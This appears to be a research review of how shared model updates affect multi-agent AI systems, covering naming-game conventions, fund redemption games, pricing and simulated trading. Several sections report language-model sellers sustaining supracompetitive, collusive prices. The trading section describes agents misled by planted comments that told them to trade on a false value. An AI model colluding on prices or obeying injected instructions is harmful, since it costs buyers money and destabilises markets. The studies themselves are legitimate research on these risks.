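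The same convention can be much more fragile on one model than on another. Agents on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 both hold to M when nobody disturbs them, but overturning M takes 16 dissenters on Llama 2 and 10 on Llama 3.1. Upgrading from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 could therefore make the convention easier to break without changing any agent's behavior. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues that, when language-model agents form social norms, groups that behave identically can be in different states, some more stable than others. Monitoring a market's prices or contract terms before and after an update would miss this kind of change.

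### Whether updated agents behave like a committed minority

If updated agents acted like a committed minority, many updates would involve enough agents to change the population's convention. An updated share of one half, as in the packaging market, exceeds the threshold in seven of the eight cases, and the 14 percent that a popular new model might reach within a month exceeds it in three.

Committed agents are influential largely because they never adapt. A Llama 3.1 agent keeps using the same name 99.4 percent of the time if its first meeting succeeds, and switches 97.3 percent of the time if it fails. Suppose all ordinary agents followed this rule exactly and looked only at their last meeting. An ordinary agent using the old name would then switch whenever it met a committed agent, while the committed agent would not. The number of agents using the old name would fall at each such meeting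 and never rise, so even a single committed agent would eventually convert the whole group.

Suppose updated agents start with the new name but follow the same rule as everyone else. When an updated and an unchanged agent fail to match, each switches to the other's name, so the number of agents using each name stays the same. The new name never spreads, however many agents were updated.

Real agents consider more than one meeting, which is presumably why most conventions in the table can withstand a few dissenters. But the example shows why a committed-minority threshold is likely to be too low for agents that adapt. It also helps explain why most of the thresholds are below one half, the point at which unchanged agents in the earlier two-convention game had reason to switch.

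Updated agents may not even start using the new name, because an update leaves their memories in place, and these contain only successes with the old name. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran groups with such one-sided memories and no committed agents. On three of the four models, the groups kept the name they remembered, even if it was the weak one. Agents moved to any of these three models would probably keep using the old convention.

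The exception was Llama 3.1, whose agents abandoned Q immediately although they remembered only successes with it. This suggests a rough prediction for an update that reaches every agent. Groups on Llama 2 settled on Q in 4 of 40 runs, and with no dissenters they kept it. If such a group moved to Llama 3.1 with its memories intact, its agents would be in the same position as those Llama 3.1 agents and should also abandon Q immediately. The prediction is based on only a few runs per model, and it compares separate groups that each used one model throughout.

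Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, provide more direct evidence on memory. They replaced a single agent's model partway through a series of connected tasks in shopping, travel planning or web search. The new model received the old model's complete record, including its reasoning, and tended to pick up its habits. A small Qwen model that normally typed short product searches wrote more detailed ones after receiving a larger model's record, and its success rate on the remaining shopping tasks rose by about 35 percentage points. The large model, when given the small one's record, mentioned budgets and checked its work almost as rarely as the small one did.

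The effect persisted when the researchers compared only cases in which both records contained the same successes and failures, so inheriting better or worse results does not fully explain it. Removing the reasoning from the record weakened the effect, and replacing the record with a summary usually weakened it further.

How a deployer stores an agent's memory could therefore affect whether a convention survives an update. An agent that keeps full records has more examples of the old behavior to follow than one that keeps short summaries. Choi and colleagues note that the current Claude, GPT and Gemini models do not reveal their raw reasoning to deployers, so the records of most commercial agents would lack the reasoning that carried many of these habits. In the naming game, however, a plain list of past choices and scores was enough to keep most groups on their old name.

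An updated agent behaves most like a committed agent when it can't tell that its new behavior is causing failures. For example, the 2023 version of GPT-4 that added formatting marks around its programs would have kept adding them however often a deployer's software rejected the result. Similarly, an agent that sees only "no deal" may not learn that the way it quoted delivery was the reason. Agents that see clear results and remember them should adapt more often.

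### Why a test of one updated agent can mislead

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) show in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that the option a model says it prefers can be a poor guide to what a group will do, so asking a new version for its preference before an update may mislead a deployer. They studied the naming game with four models and 11 pairs of words, many of them with social meaning.

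Running thousands of language-model agents would have been too expensive, so the researchers built a table for each model showing how likely it was to choose each word given each possible memory. With two words to choose from, an agent that remembers up to five meetings can have 1,365 different memories. They then simulated groups of any size by drawing choices from the table, and confirmed that the results closely matched those of real model calls.

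Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

- It amplified some of them. Llama agents that leaned towards one word when alone settled on it far more often as a group.
- It created preferences where there had been none. GPT-4o was neutral between "White" and "African", but groups usually settled on "African".
- It reversed others. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

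Group size strongly affected which word a group settled on. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", groups of 3 settled on "African" in 60 percent of runs, groups of 10 in 72 percent, groups of 100 in 98 percent and groups of 1,000 in nearly all of them. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group they average out and the model's slight tendencies determine the outcome. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

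A test can therefore miss an important difference between two models. When choosing between "her" and "his", single agents on all four models had nearly identical preferences, but groups on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". If two versions of one model differed in this way, a deployer who tested one agent on each would find no change. A pilot with ten agents would be only somewhat better, because chance still strongly affects the outcome at that size.

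Testing single agents can still be useful, because the tables that predicted the groups' behavior came entirely from individual responses. But the tests must cover the histories that agents will actually have, not just an empty memory. For a game with two options and five remembered meetings, that takes 1,365 questions. A real negotiation has far too many possible histories to list, so a deployer would have to sample them.

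The tables also show whether a settled convention is stable on a given model. Flint and colleagues calculated what happens in a very large group when a few agents deviate from a word that everyone uses. For most models and word pairs, either both words were stable or only the strong one was. A provider could run the same calculation on a new version before release. If the market's current convention were unstable on that version, updating every agent would probably end it. The calculation does not yet cover partial updates, because every group in the study used a single model.

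An update could also change how readily agents follow a majority. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports on an experiment by the computational social scientist Giordano De Marzo and colleagues with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent saw which of two meaningless options every other agent had chosen and then chose again, with no memory and no reward for agreeing. Most models tended to follow the majority, but to very different degrees. The largest group that could still reach agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested.

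A group of 200 agents would have been well within the size limit for agreement with GPT-4 Turbo but well above the limit with its successor, GPT-4o, so an upgrade could have removed the group's ability to agree. More capable models generally sustained agreement in larger groups, but this pair shows that a newer model does not always have a higher limit. Real agents also have rewards and memories, which might have kept such a group in agreement despite the upgrade.

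In these groups, any agent can meet or observe any other, but many markets are less well mixed. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), agents interacted only with their neighbors in a network. The number of conventions fell quickly, and after about 200 rounds half of the runs had three or fewer left, but only a minority reached a single convention early in the experiment. Where several local conventions coexist, the share of updated agents within each cluster matters more than their share of the whole market.

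### Investors on one model who expect different things

All of these results could give the impression that agents on the same model act as a block. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, found a case in which they don't. They studied a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom must decide whether to redeem their share now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that money, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, which hurts those who stay. If *W* investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

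2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*),

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing.

At θ = 0.6, an agent that stays earns 1.20 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and only 0.79 if all 29 others do. An agent should stay if enough others stay and redeem if enough others redeem, so everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both equilibria. Both equilibria exist for θ between 0.5 and 0.77. Below that range everyone should redeem, and above it everyone should stay.

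The researchers compared two kinds of AI investors. One kind used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each action pays. The other kind used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to make a single decision from a written description of the fund. Every language-model investor received the same description, and the model's randomness setting was zero.

Outside the middle range of θ, both the Q-learning and the language-model investors did what the theory predicts. Within that range, the Q-learning investors all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. In the same range, some of the language-model investors redeemed while others stayed.

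Their written reasoning showed why. The investors almost always calculated correctly how many redemptions would make it unprofitable to stay (at θ = 0.55, for example, their average answer was 13.6 and the correct one was 13.3), but they disagreed about what the others would do. Some stayed because they expected everyone to choose the better equilibrium. Others redeemed because they expected the rest to play safe, thought both actions equally likely, or wanted to guard against the worst case. Tiny numerical differences between runs of the model were apparently enough to change its reasoning.

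This is evidence against treating all agents on one model as a single block, as in the stag hunt example with 40 agents. When a problem has several defensible answers, an update may change the behavior of some agents and not others, even if their prompts are identical.

However, the disagreement depends on what the investors know. When each received a slightly different private estimate of θ, they all redeemed if their estimate fell below the same cutoff. In one run at θ = 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 redeemed, but only because their estimates differed. Investors in real markets usually have somewhat different information, so their reasoning could be more uniform than in the first version of the experiment. An update that shifted this shared cutoff would push them all in the same direction.

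An update can change which choice earns more even when investors remain divided. Suppose 12 investors redeem at θ = 0.6 under the old model. Those who stay earn about 1.11, more than the 1 they would get by redeeming. If a new version makes investors more pessimistic about one another and 22 redeem, those who stay earn only 0.96 and would have done better to redeem. A change in the model's predictions about other investors could cause this shift even if its calculations stayed the same.

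Anand and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only the wording of the description. When they removed all references to funds and money, more investor agents expected the others to cooperate, and fewer redeemed. Every agent received the new wording at once, but they did not all make the same choice.

The Q-learning investors coordinated better than the language-model investors, but this did not always leave them better off. In another version of the experiment, the fund could default and pay nothing to investors who had stayed, but the average return was unchanged. The language-model investors behaved almost exactly as before. The Q-learning investors, however, lowered their estimate of the return from staying after each default, and they ended up redeeming even when staying was clearly better. An investment firm that replaced one kind of agent with the other would change how its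 agents respond to risk as well as how closely their decisions match.

### Replacing models during play

A few experiments have replaced a model in a working group of agents. In *TeamTR* (2026), researchers trained three Qwen models of different sizes to solve problems as a team. Partway through training, they replaced the smallest with a newer model larger than any of the three. The team's score on competition mathematics immediately dropped by 18 percent, then gradually recovered. The drop largely disappeared when the researchers first adjusted the new model on 500 sample situations to fit the team's way of communicating. A stronger model can thus make a group perform worse at first because it and the other models have not been trained to work together.

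*LatBridge* (2026) also replaces one agent's model at a time, in systems whose agents exchange internal model data instead of text, and measures how accurately they complete tasks. The agents in both studies work towards a common goal. No published experiment appears to have replaced the model under many agents at once during a coordination game, the case most relevant to shared updates.

The simplest design would extend the naming game. A group of 24 agents on one dated version of a model would settle on a name. Researchers would then move *k* of the agents to the next version, leave all memories and prompts unchanged, and run the game for 30 more rounds. They would repeat the experiment with *k* at 1, 3, 6, 12, 18 and 24. If the convention survives at *k* = 1 but breaks at *k* = 12, it can withstand a change in one agent but not an update shared by half the group.

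Four comparisons would help explain the result:

- Reconnecting the same *k* agents to the old version would show how much disruption comes from the procedure itself.
- Replacing them with *k* committed agents would test whether updated agents are as disruptive as a committed minority.
- Clearing the updated agents' memories would show how far past experience protects the convention.
- Updating the *k* agents one at a time, several rounds apart, would show whether it matters that they change together.

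After a break, the researchers could also restore the old version and see whether the old name returns.

With 24 meetings per round and two choices per meeting, the 30 rounds after the change take 1,440 model calls. The main test alone, with six values of *k*, two starting names and 20 runs of each combination, would take about 350,000 calls. The method of Flint and colleagues would require far fewer. Two tables of 1,365 memories, one for each version, would be enough to simulate every combination as often as needed, and a smaller number of runs with real agents could be used to check the results.

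The researchers should include at least one pair of names on which groups on the two versions settle differently. If groups on both versions strongly favor M and the old convention is M, the update gives the agents no reason to leave it, and the experiment would make conventions look safer than they are. The researchers could also reverse the payoffs, so that agents earn points for choosing different names, to test the prediction that a partial update does less harm in such games.

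## Competing sellers that take prices from the same model

The coordination experiments kept each agent's model fixed, but one theory of pricing includes a shared model's retraining in the game. In *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu (2026) ask whether competing sellers that follow one model's advice can end up with supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the competitive level. The paper's first version, *LLM Collusion*, gives the full derivation.

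### A model retrained on its own advice

Suppose two sellers of cardboard boxes each choose a high or a low price in every round. If both price high, each earns 3, and if both price low, each earns 2. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other 1.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which pricing low always earns a seller 0.5 more. (Cao and Hu write the four payoffs as 2*r*, 2, 2 + *r* and *r*, with *r* between 1 and 2. Here *r* is 1.5.)

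Both sellers ask the same model for a price and follow its advice. Two numbers describe the model:

- The propensity *h* is the chance that the model leans towards high prices in a given round. The lean is the same for both sellers.
- The fidelity *f* is the chance that the advice to each seller matches that lean. Mismatches are independent between the sellers.

With *f* at 0.85, the chance *q* that a seller receives high-price advice is 0.15 + 0.7*h*.

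After every *b* rounds, the provider retrains the model. It compares the average profit after high-price advice with the average profit after low-price advice, and raises *h* if the high-price advice earned more. The expected difference is

Δ = 2(*r* − 1) − *rf*(1 − *f*)/[*q*(1 − *q*)].

At *h* = 0.2, sellers earn an average profit of 2.34 after high-price advice and 2.27 after low-price advice, because a seller that receives high-price advice has a high-priced rival 56 percent of the time, against 18 percent for a seller that receives low-price advice. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of a seller's own price with the effect of its rival getting the same advice. At *h* = 0.1, a seller with high-price advice has a high-priced rival only 42 percent of the time, and sellers earn more after low-price advice, at 2.25 against 2.13.

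The two profits are equal at *h* = 0.154 and *h* = 0.846. Cao and Hu prove that, when batches are very large, a model that starts above 0.154 moves to 0.846 and one that starts below it moves to 0. These two ranges of starting points are the basins. The rise in *h* stops at 0.846 because a higher *h* makes a seller with low-price advice more likely to have a high-priced rival and earn 3.5. At *h* = 0.95, this happens 69 percent of the time, and low-price advice earns 3.03 on average, against 2.77 for high-price advice.

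Each retraining adds Δ, multiplied by a step size, to the log-odds ln[*h*/(1 − *h*)]. This example uses the largest step size that Cao and Hu allow, which is 1, and batches so large that chance has no effect. If *h* starts at 0.20, the first retraining raises the log-odds by 0.07 from −1.39, and *h* becomes 0.21. If *h* starts at 0.10, it lowers the log-odds by 0.11 from −2.20, and *h* becomes 0.09. The two paths then continue as follows.

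| Retrainings | Start above the boundary: *h* (share of high-price advice) | Start below the boundary: *h* (share of high-price advice) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 (29%) | 0.10 (22%) |
| 5 | 0.30 (36%) | 0.04 (18%) |
| 10 | 0.54 (53%) | 0.01 (16%) |
| 20 | 0.82 (73%) | under 0.001 (15%) |
| Long run | 0.846 (74%) | 0 (15%) |

Two models that at first differ by 7 percentage points in how often they advise a high price end up 59 points apart. The divergence is more believable than its pace. Cao and Hu note that providers typically release major updates every 6 to 12 months. If each release counts as one retraining, the model that starts higher would take 5 to 10 years to advise a high price more than half the time, and the shrinking steps in their simulation would make it slower still.

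### Why larger batches make the outcome more certain

With small batches, chance can move a model across the boundary. A model that starts at *h* = 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and the boundary lies at −1.71. When the model is retrained after a single round, its log-odds rise by 6 if both sellers priced high, fall by 4 if both priced low, and fall by 2 if the prices differed. Either fall crosses the boundary, and the probability of one or the other is 63 percent. So most models that should end with high prices are below the boundary after one retraining.

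Averaging over *b* rounds divides the random error by √*b*. The table compares the error in the first retraining with the outcomes of Cao and Hu's simulation, which ran 20 models from *h* = 0.5 for each batch size. The expected first step leaves a model 1.9 above the boundary in log-odds, so only a downward error of at least 1.9 can move it across.

| Rounds per retraining (*b*) | Typical random error in the first retraining | Runs that ended with high prices |
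|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 3 of 20 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 14 of 20 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 19 of 20 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 20 of 20 |

The same reasoning explains how fast the uncertain region shrinks. A model that starts a distance *d* from the boundary ends on the wrong side only if the accumulated error exceeds *d*. Later errors matter less because the steps shrink, so the accumulated error also stays proportional to 1/√*b*. The outcome is uncertain only for starting points within about that distance of the boundary. If the region extended 0.10 to either side at *b* = 100, it would extend about 0.01 at *b* = 10,000. Cao and Hu prove this rate and also prove that the chance of a wrong outcome from any fixed distance falls exponentially as *b* grows.

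A provider that collected pricing data for months between releases would have very large batches. Random variation in the data would then almost never move a model across the boundary, so the main remaining cause would be changes that the provider makes for other reasons.

### When an unrelated update crosses the boundary

Cao and Hu don't model such changes, but their equations can be used to calculate the effects of one. Suppose the two box sellers have settled at *h* = 0.846, and the provider trains its model to sound fairer to consumers. If this lowers *h* to 0.10, high-price advice falls from 74 to 22 percent at once, and later retraining lowers it further, to 15 percent. Each seller's average profit eventually drops from 2.74 to 2.15 per round. The change hurts the sellers but helps their customers, who now usually pay the low price.

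If the update lowers *h* only to 0.20, the first day looks almost the same, with high-price advice at 29 percent. But the model is still above the boundary, so retraining slowly brings the high prices back. Conversely, an update that raises *h* from 0.10 to 0.20 looks harmless in a test but starts a long, unintended rise to high prices.

An update can also move the boundary. If it lowers fidelity from 0.85 to 0.80, the boundary moves to 0.33, so a model with *h* = 0.25 leads to low prices instead of high ones. Every starting point leads to low prices when fidelity is below about 0.79, and to high prices when fidelity is perfect. Firms usually reduce the randomness of a pricing model's answers to make them consistent, and Cao and Hu point out that this raises fidelity.

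The high-price outcome is not a Nash equilibrium between the sellers. At *h* = 0.846, a seller that ignored the advice and always priced low would earn 3.11 per round instead of 2.74. High prices last because both sellers keep following the model, an assumption Cao and Hu justify by the cost of overriding an automated system. A shared update is only one of several ways the high prices could end, since they might not survive a change by one seller.

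A partial update could benefit buyers more than a complete one. If one seller keeps the old version, and the two versions favor high or low prices independently of each other, high-price advice gives no information about the rival's price. Low prices then earn 0.5 more in every comparison, and retraining lowers both propensities. A complete update that left *h* near 0.846 would keep prices high. This inference fits Cao and Hu's revised paper, which finds that using different providers pushes prices towards the competitive level.

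Two of Cao and Hu's assumptions are doubtful. In Anand and colleagues' fund experiment, copies of one model with identical instructions split between redeeming and staying, which suggests that fidelity may be well below 1 even with randomness turned off. Cao and Hu also assume that the provider trains on the sellers' results. They cite data-sharing policies at Google, Anthropic and xAI, but Anthropic's change concerned its consumer terms, and most pricing agents would use a business connection. Where providers don't report or collect profits, Cao and Hu suggest that sellers' continued use of the advice could serve as a proxy for success, but this would be a much weaker signal.

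### High prices that depend on watching rivals

Sellers can also keep prices high by reacting to one another, even when the advice they get has no shared bias. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that language-model sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own, and that innocuous-looking phrases in their prompts substantially changed how high the prices were.

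Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, analyze the simplest threat that could support such prices: each seller prices high until it detects undercutting, then prices competitively forever. Let δ be the weight that a seller puts on the next round's profit relative to this round's, and *m* the chance that its rival detects an undercut. With the box sellers' payoffs, undercutting gains 0.5 now and puts 1 per round at risk later, so high prices last only if

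δ ≥ 0.5/(0.5 + *m*).

The required δ is 0.33 if detection is certain and 0.83 if *m* is 0.1. An update that made an agent less patient, or worse at reading price histories, could therefore end high prices. Rolling back the update would not restore them under this strategy, because the punishment is permanent.

Keppo and colleagues then ran markets with real language models, instructing agents either to be "patient" or to value only the current round. The table gives the average price relative to the competitive level, from ten runs per row with a DeepSeek model and five with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

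| Sellers | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| One cannot see its rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Two patient agents told to avoid collusion | – | −29% |
| Models of 32 and 14 billion parameters | +21% | – |
| Five patient agents | +3% | – |

Differences between sellers weakened coordination in both columns, but mismatched sellers using GPT-5-mini still charged far more than DeepSeek's matched pair. Calling coordination "fragile" therefore fits the older, smaller DeepSeek model but is doubtful for GPT-5-mini. The pair with different model sizes took more than twice as long to settle but ended at nearly the same price. Sellers running different versions of a model may therefore still coordinate if they can see each other's prices, contrary to what Cao and Hu's mechanism suggests.

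The instruction to avoid collusion is the closest thing to a shared update in these experiments, because both sellers received it. The average price was 2.31 without it and 1.04 with it, and each unit cost 1.00 to supply. Buyers gained, but the sellers lost nearly all their margin, and a real seller might leave the market at that price. GPT-5-mini was also poor at maximizing profit. Without the instruction it charged more than the monopoly price of 1.92, so its prices may reflect how it reads instructions more than they reflect strategy. Each run used the same instructions throughout, so the experiment did not test whether adding the instruction later would bring down an established high price.

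Whether sellers settle on high prices depends as much on the number of sellers as on the model. Five DeepSeek agents never reached stable high prices within 1,000 rounds. A market with 150 packaging sellers probably has no stable high prices for an update to disrupt, but a town with two petrol stations might.

### One seller that stops playing along

In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) prove how far prices fall when people replace some of the AI sellers. In their market, customers buy only from the cheapest of *N* sellers, costs are zero and the highest possible price is 1. The AI sellers may hold the price at 1 by threatening to cut prices if anyone undercuts them.

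One seller then replaces the model with a person who follows a "no-regret" strategy, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have. If that seller's profit was no higher than the median, the market price falls to at most about (ln *N* + 1)/*N*, which is 0.33 with 10 sellers and 0.06 with 100.

The proof bounds what the defector can earn. All sellers together earn at most 1 per round, so a seller at or below the median earns no more than about 2/*N*. Because the AI strategies form an equilibrium, this seller cannot earn noticeably more by switching to a no-regret strategy. If its rivals kept their prices high after the switch, it would undercut them and earn much more than 2/*N*, so their prices must be low.

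When *M* sellers defect, the price is at most about *M*/*e*^(*M*−1), however many sellers there are and whatever the others do. This limit is 0.74 for two defectors and 0.09 for five. If an update made 5 of 100 agents defect, the price would be more than 90 percent below its maximum. In the forecast-sharing market, by contrast, cooperation survived until 25 of 100 agents changed.

The result has two exceptions. The price can stay near 1 if the defector was the most profitable seller, because the others' threats may not have been aimed at it. It can also stay near 1 after a single defection if the remaining AI sellers form a new equilibrium that takes the defector into account, which they might do if they reason afresh from recent prices but could not do with a fixed strategy.

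### The same model in different software

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) show that the software around a model can determine whether prices stay high. Their sellers offered identical goods, and the cheapest won all the customers. Agents that saw the full record of their rival's prices and chose one price every period kept prices above the competitive level. When agents instead saw a summary of past results and chose a set of price probabilities every 25 periods, prices moved towards the competitive level.

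A vendor might adopt the second design to save money, since it calls the model far less often. That change could end high prices for all its customers without a new base model. Because vendors' designs can differ, one model update may raise prices in one vendor's product and leave them unchanged in another's, so a provider could not judge the effect from the model alone.

Model settings also affect prices. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), language models designed complete pricing rules instead of choosing each price. GLM-5, a Chinese model released in February 2026, produced the highest prices of any human or AI group when its reasoning mode was on. If a provider turned on such a mode by default, the sellers using its model might all raise prices without noticing the change.

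### Updates to the buyers' agents

Some harmful patterns depend on the software that shops for buyers. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated shopping agents that favor products near the top of a list. These agents followed a formula calibrated to measured biases of real language models, while a platform and six sellers learned by trial and error. The platform learned to rank products by what sellers paid, and the sellers learned to write manipulative descriptions. Consumer surplus (here the quality of the chosen product minus its price) fell by 37.1 percent.

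The agents' bias towards certain list positions caused most of the harm to buyers, lowering consumer surplus by 29.4 percent on its own. When Affonso removed it and left only the agents' susceptibility to manipulative descriptions, buyers did about 10 percent better than in the fair market. A provider that trained this bias out of a widely used model could therefore end an arrangement that platforms and sellers had profited from without any agreement between them. The simulation left the bias out from the start, so it is unknown how quickly rankings would improve after a real update. If an update introduced a new bias, platforms and sellers could exploit that instead.

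### What real markets show

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations and predates language-model pricing. Cao and Hu cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins in two-station markets rose by 28 percent once both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Keppo and colleagues add that margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted them. This fits the idea that one independent seller can keep prices down, but the evidence is about firms adopting algorithms, not updating ones they already use.

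Alibaba uses a language model to recommend prices to sellers on its second-hand marketplace Xianyu, and Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI determines some of its domestic fares. Neither case shows that competitors coordinated, and Keppo and colleagues consider such systems too recent for large-scale public data. Once the data exist, researchers could look for the effect by comparing margins before and after a model update in towns with two petrol stations, where both, one or neither of the stations uses the updated model.

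## Market simulations with agents on shared models

In a simulated market, researchers can choose how many agents share a model and then watch the price, which nobody can yet do with real traders. Results from the main simulations seem to conflict on whether the number of agents per provider matters. Ross and colleagues conclude that spreading agents across more providers would not address the main cause of correlated trading. Kohli finds that concentration does not affect market-wide selling but greatly affects the damage from one provider's mistake.

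### Whether models from one provider trade alike

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that differed in recent price trends, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between an asset's price and its value. Some agreement between models is harmless, since every sensible trader would buy a $100 share that is worth $120. The researchers therefore estimated how each model responds to the gap between price and value and subtracted that response from its trades. They then measured how strongly the remainders correlated for each of the 21 pairs of models.

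Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. Scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test, together with whether the two models shared a provider, explained 58 percent of the variation in this correlation between pairs. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference.

That null result is weak evidence. The paper lists eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same provider. The models within a pair can also be quite different, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents that share an update run copies of the same model, and the panel doesn't include two copies of any model.

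In Ross and colleagues' own theory, the choice of provider can affect the correlation between agents. They write each agent's remainder as the sum of three parts: one shared by all agents in the market, one shared only by agents on the same model family, and one unique to the agent. Mixing providers removes the family part from the correlation between agents on different model families. An update to one provider's model would affect its agents mainly through the family part.

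In one market simulation, most of the behavior common to all agents came from giving them the same starting cash and shares, which made them reach their limits at similar times. Real investors start with more varied holdings.

### A market that follows the true value

The simulated market has one asset and lasts 100 rounds. The asset is worth 100 at first, 120 from round 33 and 90 from round 66. Language-model agents receive a noisy estimate of this value and trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random. The price rises when purchases exceed sales and falls when sales exceed purchases. Ross and colleagues measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

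The error shrank as language models replaced more of the noise traders. Agents that made the same correct judgment pushed the price to its new level quickly. Each run used only one language model, and the three models differed mainly in how much they ordered per dollar of mispricing.

| Model | Order size per dollar of mispricing | Tracking error without noise traders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
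| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Switching every agent from the Gemini model to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would therefore raise the error by more than half, but the price would still follow the value.

Under the same price rule, an update can even make the market unstable. Suppose the agents' combined orders close half of any gap each round, so a gap of 20 shrinks to 10 and then to 5. An update then makes half of the agents order nine times as much. Their orders now move the price by 2.5 times the gap, so from a gap of 20 it overshoots by 30, and then by 45 in the other direction. If only one agent in 100 changed this way, the orders would close 54 percent of the gap instead of 50. The market becomes unstable once more than 37.5 percent of the agents change.

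The example shows that a market can absorb a drastic change in one agent and still fail when many agents make the same change. However, Ross and colleagues did not run this case, and a ninefold increase is far outside the range they measured, where order sizes differed by about 30 percent. Limits on cash and holdings would also stop the swings from growing forever.

### When every agent reads the same false report

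In another set of runs, every agent received eight comments per round, all falsely claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments only 68 percent of orders did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When language models made up the whole market, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone.

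Ross and colleagues ran each setting only three times, with a different random seed each time, compared with five in the earlier runs. The comments also contained an instruction, so the experiment partly measures how readily the agents follow instructions. All the agents saw the same false information and each run used one model, so the results cannot show whether a mix of providers would have helped.

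Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how three models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google traded a single position, then simulated hundreds of agents that traded the same way. All three models sold everything after one fake headline. With 400 such agents, the headline crashed the market in every run, because all their orders arrived within one decision cycle.

Wang and Saxena also ran the market without fake news but with a shock the size of the 2010 Flash Crash, in which U.S. share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Simulated prices fell by 9.2 percent. When they added 400 agents whose model sells as prices fall, prices fell by 17.3 percent.

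An update could add or remove this tendency to sell into a fall. If a provider's new version had it and the old one did not, the market might look normal for months, until the next shock caused a fall almost twice as deep. Testing the new version only on calm days would miss the change.

Agents can also become more alike by reading the same documents. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song gave trading agents identical market data and varied how much the documents they retrieved overlapped. The agents could not communicate. The average correlation between two agents' actions was 0.04 when they retrieved entirely different documents and 0.41 when they retrieved the same ones. By the risk-floor formula, a large population behaves like 25 independent agents at a correlation of 0.04 and like 2.4 independent agents at 0.41.

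Song's agents traded on recorded cryptocurrency prices, which their orders could not move, so the experiment measures how similarly the agents acted but not how that similarity affects a market. It also suggests that a vendor could make many agents act more alike without changing the base model, by moving all its customers to one document collection.

### Less imitation does not mean fewer shared mistakes

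Herding requires agents to follow one another, so it can occur even if they use different models. Hansen and Lee (2025) tested AI agents for herding at the Federal Reserve in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeating an experiment previously run with 32 finance professionals in London. Eight traders take turns to buy an asset, sell it or do nothing. The asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader sees the earlier trades and a private signal of its value that is right 70 percent of the time. Traders herd if they ignore their signal and follow the majority.

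The professionals traded on their own signals in 46 to 51 percent of decisions, depending on the version of the game. Four language models did so in 61 to 97 percent, and they never herded. They mostly ignored the information in earlier trades, even when following the majority would have earned more. After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was profitable, the models herded in 47 percent of decisions.

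These results do not show that language models would make markets much calmer. In a later version of the study, Hansen and Lee (2026) report that the professionals herded in only 5 to 6 percent of decisions, so there was little herding to remove. They also suggest that agents which rely on private information may react to news in more varied ways, but this is true only if the agents' information differs. It differs in the experiment because a computer draws each signal separately, but real agents often read the same news.

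Two of the four models were successive versions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one variant of the game, Claude 3.5 traded fully in line with its signals in 37 percent of decisions, and Claude 3.7 did so in 71 percent. In another variant, both did so in every decision. The two models differed most when Hansen and Lee changed the signal colors so that red meant good news and green meant bad news. Claude 3.5 then bought on bad news and sold on good news in every decision, while Claude 3.7 traded much as before.

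Part of the difference may come from extended reasoning, which only Claude 3.7 used. Each market contained copies of a single version, so the experiment does not show what happens when an update reaches only some traders.

A short calculation gives an idea. If the asset is worth 100, a trader who reads the colors correctly buys with probability 0.7, and one who reverses them buys with probability 0.3. If a share *s* of traders reverse them, the chance that the next trader buys is

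0.7(1 − *s*) + 0.3*s* = 0.7 − 0.4*s*.

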